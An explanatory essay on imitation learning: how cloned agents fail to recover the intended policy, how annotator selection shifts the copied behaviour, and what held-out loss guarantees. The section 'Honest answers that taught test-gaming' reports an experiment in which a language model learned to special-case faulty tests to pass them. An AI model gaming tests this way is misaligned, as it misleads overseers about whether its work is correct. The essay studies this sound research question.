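# Evidence that an imitation-learned agent has recovered the intended policy

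## What it means to recover the intended policy

Imitation learning methods train an agent from examples of behaviour. The agent may be a robot, a driving system or a language model that operates software. The examples may come from a person at the controls, another program, or recordings that people have sorted and graded. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write the rules by hand and have no reliable score for success. After training, somebody has to judge whether the agent has learned what its teachers wanted. This is hard because the examples show what someone did in certain situations, while the teachers mostly care what the agent will do in others.

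### A robot, a grid and a parcel

In a toy example, a robot must fetch a parcel on a five-by-five grid of cells. At each step it moves one cell north, south, east or west, and the run ends when it reaches the parcel. Its teachers steered it by remote control from many starting cells, always along a shortest route, and recorded every run. The parcel happened to be in the north-east corner each time.

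A *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's cell and the parcel's cell. An *action* is a move. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. For example, if the robot is in the centre cell and the parcel is in the north-east corner, a sensible policy might give north and east a probability of one half each. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Textbooks call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

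Real agents rarely see the full state. A robot, for example, has little more than its cameras. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that engineers commonly give the algorithm this partial view as if it were the state and accept some loss of performance. Imitation has a further problem, because the demonstrator may have reacted to something that the recording leaves out. Shao (2025) describes in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* how such hidden factors can mislead the imitator about what the right action depended on.

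A *reward function* is a numerical score for states and actions that stands for what somebody wants. The total over a run is the return, and it usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the parcel and nothing otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. From the south-west corner, the shortest route takes eight moves and gives a discounted reward of $0.9^7$, about 0.48. A ten-move route gives $0.9^9$, about 0.39. Discounting therefore favours short routes without a separate rule about speed. It also keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end. In Santana's example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10.

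"Go to the parcel" and "go to the north-east corner" are different instructions with different reward functions, but they lead to the same moves in every recorded run. The robot and the parcel can occupy different cells in 600 ways (25 places for the parcel, 24 for the robot). The recordings can cover at most 24 of these, since the parcel never moved. The two instructions conflict in many of the other 576. For example, if the parcel is against the middle of the west wall and the robot is in the centre, a robot seeking the parcel goes west, while one seeking the corner goes north or east.

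### Three ways to learn from people

*Behaviour cloning* turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning, the kind of training that produces an image classifier. The engineer breaks the trajectories into pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took there, then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The sum shrinks as the policy gives more probability to the recorded actions. A recorded action adds about 0.11 if the policy gave it probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the policy gave it probability 0.1. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the sum usually uses the squared distance between the recorded and predicted actions instead of the logarithm. The procedure needs no reward function, and the agent never has to act during training.

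Fine-tuning a language model on written answers is also behaviour cloning, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that the model produces in sequence. The same framing applies to transcripts of an agent at work, where the state might be the contents of a webpage or the output of a tool, and the action a click, a tool call or a piece of text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* that most language agents learn this way, from trajectories that people annotated or stronger models generated.

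*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about training language models, says that the model copies the expert's path and does not learn why the path was good. This seems slightly too strong. A model can minimize the loss without learning the reason, but it may still learn it. A cloned robot may well have learned to go to the parcel. However, a robot that has learned to go to the corner achieves exactly the same loss, so the engineer cannot tell from the loss which robot they have.

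*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal, and the engineer then trains a policy to maximise that reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the motive to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a policy. On the grid, a full policy needs an entry for each of 600 states, while the reward is one line, "1 for reaching the parcel". A reward is useful here mainly because it also applies in states that nobody demonstrated. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that one of them is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good.

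In *preference-based learning* people judge behaviour instead of performing it. An annotator watches two stretches of trajectory, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the better one. *RENEW* (2026) gives the usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, in which the chance of picking $\sigma^0$ depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^0) - R(\sigma^1))}}.$$

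Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The engineer fits the scoring function $R$ to many such choices and trains a policy to score well on it. This works for tasks that people can assess but could not do themselves, such as a backflip by a jointed robot. But the score reflects whatever criteria the annotators used on the examples they saw, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it is underdetermined beyond those examples. If annotators only ever compare runs with the parcel in the corner, "reach the parcel" and "reach the corner" explain their choices equally well.

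### Whose policy?

In practice, the policy that produced the demonstrations, the policy implicit in the data that survived selection, and the policy the teachers want can all differ. Asking whether an agent has recovered "the" policy assumes that there is only one candidate.

In August 2023 Elon Musk livestreamed a drive in a Tesla running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software, which learns from video of human drivers. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that at one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled across the painted marker without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, was in the car and said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. By that figure, the demonstrators' policy is to roll through about 199 times in 200.

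Tesla did not train on all of that driving. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (quoted in Greenspun, 2023), workers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Only clips of such driving went into training, and they imply a different policy, that of human drivers at their best. Regulators intend a full stop every time. It is unclear how often these drivers came to one, but presumably it was not often, since Musk said on the livestream that Tesla had trained the system specially to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

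Suppose the fleet records 1,000 approaches to stop signs, 5 of which end in a full stop, and the graders keep the 200 tidiest, including 4 of the full stops. The demonstrators stop fully 0.5% of the time, the drivers in the kept clips 2%, and the regulators want 100%. Behaviour cloning on the kept clips targets the 2% rate, so even a perfect copy of that behaviour would stop fully at only one sign in fifty. The same issue arises with language agents. *ZeroHero* (2026), for example, clones a small agent from only the successful runs of a larger model, so its target already differs from the larger model's ordinary behaviour.

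The intended policy can be the hardest of the candidates to pin down. In its *Article 39* dossier, which argues for regulatory approval in Europe, Tesla asks for an exemption so that the system may sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to keep pace with traffic. It offers 708 sampled cases of driving above the limit, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed ones the car went no faster than the median of the surrounding vehicles. At least five former Tesla data labelers told Reuters, according to The Next Web (2026), that they routinely saw clips of the system speeding. Those cars failed to learn the intended policy if the standard is the posted limit, but some of them may have done what Tesla wanted if the standard is matching traffic. No measurement of the car can settle which standard applies, so people have to choose one before they can judge whether the car learned the intended policy.

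### Four claims about a trained agent

Suppose that the teachers have settled what they want. Someone who says that an agent "has learned the policy" could still mean any of these:

1. The agent predicts the recorded actions. In states from the demonstrations, it gives high probability to what the demonstrator did.
2. The agent behaves like the demonstrator when it runs on its own, which includes ending up in similar states about as often.
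3. The agent does as well as the teachers require by the intended reward.
4. The agent pursues the intended objective in new situations, including situations that nobody demonstrated.

The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but a later item does not always imply the earlier ones. Good prediction does not guarantee similar behaviour, because an agent acting on its own will eventually make a mistake that takes it to a state missing from the data, where, as Zhang and colleagues note, further errors can accumulate. Similar behaviour does not guarantee a high reward either. A car that drives exactly as people do will roll through stop signs, and so score badly by a regulator's standards. A robot can also earn the full return without behaving like the demonstrator, for example by always going north before east when the demonstrator mixed the two.

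The fourth claim does not follow from the first three, even when those hold perfectly. Suppose one robot always heads for the parcel and another always heads for the north-east corner, and both break ties between equally short routes in the same way. They have identical action probabilities in the 24 recorded states, so their prediction error on the recordings is also identical. With the parcel in its usual corner, neither robot ever leaves those states, so they visit the same cells equally often and collect the same return, 0.48 from the south-west corner. Any test that depends only on what a robot does in those states must give both the same result, and recording more runs would not help unless the parcel moved. If it did move, the second robot would still head for the north-east corner.

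This argument depends on the tests and the demonstrations sharing the same narrow set of situations. Teachers who scatter parcels across the whole floor and then measure the return come much closer to testing the fourth claim, and on a 600-state grid they could check every state. They can't do that on public roads or the open web, where they also may not know which feature of their data corresponds to the corner.

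Confidence that a learner will not infer "go to the corner" from recordings of a robot fetching parcels depends on a belief about how that learner fills gaps in its data. That belief needs its own evidence, which low prediction error and high return do not supply. A person would not make this mistake, and a large model that has read a great deal about parcels might not either, but some learners do pick the corner. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. That mouse learned by trial and error from a correct reward, not by imitation, so the result is little evidence of how often cloned agents make the same mistake. The choice can also vary between runs of the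 same training method. In related maze experiments on whether an agent would follow an object's colour or its shape, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that changing only the random seed could flip the answer.

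## How annotators' selection changes the policy being copied

When graders choose which recordings to keep, they change the policy that an imitation-learned agent copies. The size of the change depends on how much more likely they are to keep some recordings than others.

### The selection formula

Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory $\tau$, and $w(\tau)$ the chance that annotators keep it. Among the kept runs, that trajectory has probability

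$$p_{\text{kept}}(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,w(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,w(\tau')}.$$

The denominator is the overall fraction kept. The behaviour-cloning loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches $p_{\text{kept}}$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent result for language models, with a positive reward in place of the chance of being kept.

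An agent controls only its actions, so it helps to have a version for a single decision. If a run passes through state $s$ at most once, cloning the kept runs targets

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\bar w(s,a)}{\bar w(s)},$$

where $\bar w(s,a)$ is the fraction kept among runs that take action $a$ in $s$, and $\bar w(s)$ the fraction kept among all runs that pass through $s$. In the stop-sign example, graders kept 4 of the 5 full stops (80%) and 200 of the 1,000 approaches (20%). The new rate is therefore 0.5% × 80/20, or 2%.

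Selection can't produce behaviour that nobody recorded, because it only changes how often recorded behaviour appears. To make rare behaviour common, graders have to favour it heavily. For a clone that stops fully at 90% of signs, they would have to be 1,791 times as likely to keep a full stop as a rolling one. They would have to discard nearly all of their clips, along with anything else the clone could have learned from them.

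### Filtering, ranking, relabelling and correcting

With a strict filter, $w$ is either 0 or 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes keeping the top k% of trajectories by return, as well as a softer method that keeps every run but gives better actions more weight in the cloning loss. Engineers often filter an agent's own runs too. In one procedure from *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a robot attempts a task many times, and engineers retrain it on the successes, adding new ones each round. *OffSeeker* (2026) checks a web-research agent's transcripts for tool errors, format, answer correctness and overall quality as rated by a language model. About 33,000 pass all four checks.

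When annotators select runs by ranking them, whether a run is kept depends on which runs it is compared with. A run that is better than 80% of the others beats another run chosen at random 80% of the time, but ranks first in a random batch of ten only 13% of the time.

Relabelling keeps the run but changes its description. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of RoboCat, a robot-control model whose later training included runs relabelled with the goal they achieved. A failed attempt to reach a red block might be relabelled as a successful demonstration of reaching a blue one. The formula still holds for each goal separately, with $w$ as the chance that a run ended at that goal. It fails if annotators replace the recorded *action* with a better one, because the data can then contain actions that the demonstrator never took.

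When a person corrects an agent during a run, both of their policies shape the data. The agent's mistakes determine where the person takes over, and the person's actions become the training examples.

### Selecting for luck

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The risky action averages 2. The recorded agent chooses each action half the time, so it averages 3.5.

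An engineer who keeps only the runs that paid 10 gets a dataset in which every run took the risk. The clone always takes the risk and averages 2, which is worse than the agent it learned from. If the engineer keeps runs that paid at least 5, all of the safe runs survive and a fifth of the risky ones do, so the clone plays safe five times in six. Picking the best run from a batch can help or hurt, depending on the size of the batch:

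| Runs used for cloning | How often the clone plays safe | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 3.5 |
| Paid at least 5 | 83% | 4.5 |
| Best of each batch of 2 | 65% | 3.95 |
| Best of each batch of 10 | 35% | 3.05 |
| Paid 10 | 0% | 2 |

A batch of ten runs usually contains at least one gamble that succeeded by luck, and annotators select it. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because annotators still leave out the failed gambles.

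Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyse this problem for agents that learn to predict which action preceded a desired outcome. They prove that such an agent can reliably reproduce an outcome only if the outcome reveals nothing about how the environment's random events turned out. Winning a gamble fails this condition, because the win reveals that the random event went the gambler's way. They also note that most standard benchmarks for these methods are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem.

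Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories by features that luck did not affect, then labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the toy example, the groups would be "safe" and "risky", with averages of 5 and 2, and an engineer who asked for an average of 5 would get a clone that always plays safe. They report that ESPER scored 1.0 on a gambling task, 0.99 on the game Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, where 1.0 is the best possible average on each task. An agent conditioned on raw returns scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

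Annotators who watch a whole run may notice that it succeeded by luck, but a rule based only on the result can't detect this. For example, a filter for correct answers will keep a transcript in which a research agent got the answer right by guessing.

### Honest answers that taught test-gaming

Judging runs by their results can also go wrong when luck plays no part. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment on coding problems. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by "special-casing", which means returning the wrong answer that the faulty test expected for its input. The researchers counted special-casing as a hack and considered a program honest if it solved the stated problem.

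The experimenters first had GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a system prompt that urged it to pass the tests even by special-casing, which it did 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem and, where any were honest, kept one of those at random. A language model graded the solutions, and the experimenters then checked by hand and removed two or three hacks it had missed, leaving 146 examples. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt deleted and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

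After training on only honest solutions with the system prompt deleted, the model hacked significantly more than it had before training. In the control condition, training on the same solutions with the prompt left in reduced hacking. Training on honest solutions without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. One commenter objected that this last comparison is uneven, since the ordinary training kept the system prompt and so may have taught the model to hack only when told to. That seems right, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the untrained model.

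The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program, which was part of the training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports that 50% of these passages mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% identify a test as incorrect. In one, the model considers adding a workaround for the wrong tests, then writes correct code. Several commenters argued that training reinforced this reasoning along with the honest answer. A model that thinks more about passing tests will then hack more, since models tend to act consistently with what they have just written. The experimenters had reached much the same conclusion, and one wrote that the trained policy depends on which intermediate computations get rewarded, as well as which outputs.

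Another commenter suspected that the filter might have removed most of the problems where hacking was tempting, leaving examples where the model talks about hacking because it can't easily do it. The experimenters replied that sampling ten solutions per problem had often let them find an honest one even where hacking was common. They agreed that training on the programs without the reasoning would be a valuable test, but they had not run it.

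In the formula, $w$ depended only on the final program, while $p$ was the model's behaviour under a prompt that encouraged hacking. The kept runs therefore combined honest programs with the reasoning that the prompt had produced. A *perfect* copy of those runs would still never hack, because none of them did. But the formula describes only the target of cloning, and a model trained on 146 examples can differ a lot from that target. What the model learns also depends on its existing habits, such as a tendency to special-case tests when its reasoning expresses concern about them.

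The result also depended on the starting model. When the experimenters trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot. Every model still hacked more than it did when trained with the prompt left in. The experimenters found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it almost certainly does not explain why leading models hack today.

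Filtering out hacks can also work as intended. *Steering RL Training* tested several ways to stop a model from hacking during reinforcement learning, including removing flagged samples from the updates. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the interventions reduced hacking, and the resulting models performed at least as well as a model trained where hacking was impossible. In that work, a prompt that encouraged hacking was a separate intervention, which may explain the difference.

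### Recovering what an inconsistent teacher meant

Everyday teachers also make mistakes that they would not want a robot to copy. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey) writes each recorded action as $a = a^* + \epsilon$, where $a^*$ is the action the teacher meant and $\epsilon$ is an error. If the errors average to zero, enough data will largely solve the problem, because the clone's average action approaches $a^*$. With little data, the clone also fits the errors.

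Their method, Counter-BC, treats every action within a radius $\Delta$ of the recorded one as something the teacher might have meant. Call this set $C(s,a)$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)} \sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} \hat\pi_\theta(a' \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s),$$

where $\hat\pi_\theta$ is the policy rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one within the set. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks one action inside the set, and it doesn't matter which. Suppose a teacher pushes a joystick to 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 in four nearly identical states. With $\Delta = 0.2$, the single answer 0.5 is acceptable in all four, and a neural network will tend towards it because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

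Sagheb and Losey had 20 people each use a joystick for two minutes to teach a robot arm to play air hockey. They trained each method 50 times, on samples equivalent to 10 to 160 seconds of play. Counter-BC hit the puck more often than ordinary cloning and two other methods for imperfect teachers, and took less time per hit. It was no better than one of those methods in how far the arm travelled per hit. In simulations with artificial teachers, Counter-BC usually performed best, but a method that copies the most common action sometimes did better when the teacher was mostly right and occasionally random.

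The designer has to choose the radius $\Delta$, and the right value can't be determined from the recordings. With $\Delta = 0$ the method is ordinary cloning, and with a very large $\Delta$ the robot can ignore the teacher. In the experiments, setting $\Delta$ too large could make the method perform worse than ordinary cloning. The method also relies on the teacher's intention being simpler than the teacher's behaviour. This is reasonable when the errors come from a shaky hand, but the method can't correct a consistent bad habit, because the habit is also a simple explanation of the data. For example, if nearly every driver rolls through stop signs, the learned policy will too.

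### Choosing better demonstrations

Another approach is to leave the actions alone and drop the worst runs. Quality can matter more than quantity here. DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot demonstrations from 13 institutions, seemed to hurt the robot model OpenVLA, so its developers gave that data much less weight. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score demonstrations without asking people to grade them, using the mutual information between states and actions:

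$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The score is high when actions vary a lot overall but are easy to predict from the state. Rewarding predictability favours steady operators, while rewarding variety prevents a robot that always does the same thing from scoring well. The method, DemInf, estimates how much each step contributes to the score, averages these estimates over each run, and drops the runs with the lowest averages. Dropping individual steps would be a mistake, because the moment when a gripper closes is hard to predict but essential.

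On a simulated task of moving a can, with 300 demonstrations from operators of varying skill, filtering the demonstrations improved on training with all of them by over 10%. Results on a real arm were mixed. Hejna and colleagues collected demonstrations of two tasks, made half the demonstrations deliberately bad, and kept the half that scored highest. Training on this filtered half beat training on a random half for both tasks. But on the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations did slightly better than training on the filtered half. The researchers suggest that the robot needed the extra data to learn to interpret its camera images.

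Predictable behaviour is not always good. Hejna and colleagues note that a robot that pauses for a long time is very predictable and may score well while making no progress. An operator who reacts to something the cameras miss will look erratic and may score badly. The method would probably also worsen the stop-sign problem, since the rare driver who stops fully is the unpredictable one.

Teachers who have a small set of trusted demonstrations can use them to sort a larger, messier set. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps actions that lead to states the experts visited. These would include useful recoveries, such as a driver steering back after drifting onto the shoulder. Keeping only actions that resemble the trusted data would discard that steering, because the experts never drifted. The paper's method beat earlier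 ones on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five. Teachers still have to choose the trusted set well, because it defines what counts as good.

### Corrections that come too late

People who supervise an agent and take over when it errs often react late, because they get distracted or wait to see whether the agent will recover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

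Some methods also use the timing of takeovers, labelling the steps just before a takeover as bad and all others as acceptable. Delay makes these labels wrong. Suppose a car makes a bad turn and the supervisor takes over 30 steps later. Marking only the last 5 steps as bad leaves the turn labelled acceptable. Marking the last 30 catches the turn, but also penalises the sensible things the car did afterwards, such as slowing down. Zhu and colleagues tried both lengths and found that marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly.

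In their own method, LfDI, supervisors rate how late they intervened on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had happened or that they could no longer prevent. If a supervisor took over during one stretch of driving but not during another, and was at least as tolerant in the first, the first must contain more error. The method fits a cost to many such comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, and trains the agent both to copy the supervisor and to avoid high-cost actions.

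On a simulated highway with human supervisors, LfDI's car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, against 85% for a method that only copied the corrections and 100% for one that labelled the moments before each takeover. The advantage was smaller at a simulated intersection, where LfDI had fewer crashes than copying alone (40% against 45%) but completed the turn about equally often. LfDI also depends on honest ratings of delay. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' ratings on the highway with rough guesses, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

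One experiment isolated the effect of delayed corrections using a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor because the humanoid is too hard for people to control. The humanoid learned only by copying corrections, from datasets of equal size. Its average reward was 4,165 with prompt corrections, 3,714 with moderately late ones, and 3,343 with very late ones.

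## What prediction error on held-out demonstrations shows

To measure held-out error, an engineer trains the agent on some of the demonstrations and checks how well it predicts the actions in the rest. This catches an agent that has only memorised its training data, and it does not require running the robot.

A low held-out error is good evidence that the agent predicts the demonstrator's actions, but weaker evidence that it can do the task.

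### How small errors grow

Suppose the parcel robot's teachers had recorded only one route, east along the southern edge of the floor and then north up the eastern edge. A robot that turns north too early enters a cell with no recorded examples, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take it further from the route. A held-out test does not measure this *compounding error*, because every prediction in the test starts from a state that the demonstrator reached, even if the robot predicted the previous step incorrectly.

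Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visits. A run has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's policy, then

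$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

There are two factors of $T$ because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100. The total cost of a 100-step run can't exceed 100, so the bound is useless here. For the bound to guarantee that mistakes add at most a tenth of the maximum cost, the error rate would have to be at most 0.1% for a 100-step run and 0.01% for a 1,000-step run.

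Two robots with the same held-out error of 1% can spend very different amounts of a 100-step run in error, depending on how well they recover from mistakes. If mistakes occur independently, the chance of an error-free run is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A robot that recovers from every mistake immediately will make one per run on average, while a robot that never recovers from its first mistake will be wrong for about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

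The bad cases in the proof can actually occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time, with an error rate of $\epsilon$ when it sees the correct previous item. When it has to rely on its own previous output, a wrong item leads to more wrong items until a second error happens to cancel the first. With $\epsilon$ at 1%, the paper's formula gives about 29 wrong items in a sequence of 100.

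### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let that policy run, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation. In the basic version, the expert never takes over, unlike the supervisors in the previous section. The learner continues through its own mistakes, so the data include the states those mistakes lead to.

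This allows a better bound. Let $\epsilon$ now be the learner's error rate in the states that *it* visits, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. With 1% error, 100 steps and $u = 3$, the bound is 3 instead of 100. If even the expert cannot recover from a wrong action, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

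Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a floating track that a badly steered kart falls off. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps by the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations did not show what to do when pressed up against one.

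The $uT\epsilon$ bound applies to any policy, however it was trained. A team could therefore use the expert's answers only for testing, and a low error rate in the states the learner itself reaches would be much stronger evidence than an ordinary held-out score. The team would have to run the agent and keep an expert available, which removes most of the effort saved by testing on held-out demonstrations. The test also couldn't distinguish the corner-seeking robot from the parcel-seeking one unless the parcel moved.

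### What a low log loss guarantees

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when the engineer minimises the log loss (the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ given earlier), plain cloning often doesn't need far more demonstrations on long tasks than interactive methods like DAgger do. The quadratic bound had seemed to imply that it would.

They assume that the learner chooses from a set of policies $\Pi$ that contains the demonstrator's policy. Theorists call this *realizability*. To compare two policies, they look at the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ that the policies give to whole trajectories, and use the squared Hellinger distance:

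$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

This is 0 if the two policies produce the same trajectories equally often, and 2 if they have no trajectories in common. After training on $n$ demonstrations, the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that they always do the same thing in the same state, the learner loses at most $4R\,D_H^2$ in expected reward. Here $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. Writing $J$ for expected reward this time, so that higher is better, the two results together give

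$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Suppose a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the set has a million policies, and the engineer wants 95% confidence. The logarithm is then about 17.5. The learner's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the demonstrator's with 1,000 demonstrations, and at most 1.4 points below with 10,000. The formula does not include run length, so the guarantee is the same for 100 steps as for 1,000.

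The proof compares the learner and the demonstrator when they start in the same state and face the same random outcomes. They visit the same states until they first choose different actions, so the probability that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. Recordings of the demonstrator are therefore enough to estimate it. The learner earns the same as the demonstrator if they never disagree, and at most $R$ less if they do.

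By the same reasoning, held-out log loss gives a lower bound on how often the learner matches the demonstrator for a whole run, provided the demonstrator is deterministic and the set of actions is discrete. If $L$ is the mean total log loss per held-out run, the probability of a match is at least $e^{-L}$. A loss of 0.01 per step over 100 steps gives $L = 1$, and so at least a 37% chance of a perfect match, which is compatible with failure on most runs. A loss of 0.001 per step over the same length gives at least a 90% chance.

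So a 1% error rate over 100 steps is as worrying as it was before. Foster and colleagues changed the estimate of how many demonstrations are needed to reduce the error. Their bound on the loss is proportional to $R$ alone, while the older bound was proportional to $R$ times the number of steps. If the reward can grow with the number of steps, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, no interactive method can do better in general. Interaction can still help in particular cases, such as when the policy has separate parameters for each time step.

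The assumptions matter a lot in practice. A human demonstrator may react to things the cameras miss, or remember something from a minute ago, so that no policy in the learner's set matches theirs. Foster and colleagues note that the bound can then regain its factor for the length of the run. People are also inconsistent, and when a demonstrator acts partly at random, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so a tenfold improvement takes about a hundred times as much data. This randomness also makes the raw loss harder to interpret, since even a perfect copy can't predict random choices.

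The size of the policy set is also a problem. A network with a million 16-bit parameters could in principle represent $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ policies, and for a set that large the formula requires about 89 million demonstrations before it guarantees anything about a success rate. Finer measures of complexity lower this number, but I don't expect anyone to certify a large robot model with this bound soon.

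Foster and colleagues' experiments matched the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clone did not get noticeably worse relative to the expert as runs got longer. The expert was a neural network and the clone had the same architecture, so realizability held by design.

### Continuous actions

The argument about the first disagreement works for moves on a grid or words in a sentence, where the learner can match the demonstrator exactly. It fails for a steering angle, because the two disagree even if the demonstrator steers by 3.2 degrees and the learner by 3.2001. When both policies are deterministic, the Hellinger distance between them will usually be at its maximum, however close the angles are.

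*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that on some tasks, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in operation than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. Smooth means roughly that similar states lead to similar actions. This happens even though the expert is also smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, in the sense that the effects of a small nudge die away exponentially quickly. For example, a 1-millimetre error that grows by 10% per step would reach nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

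The construction uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would be a poor imitation of either expert. A learner that imitates well will therefore destabilise at least one of the systems, and its small errors there will grow.

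The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. It may not apply to policies that predict a *chunk* of several actions and carry it out before looking again, as many robot policies do, or to diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In a simulation of the hard case, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions helped further. In the long run, however, sending no commands at all did better than every learned policy. Ordinary cloning also avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

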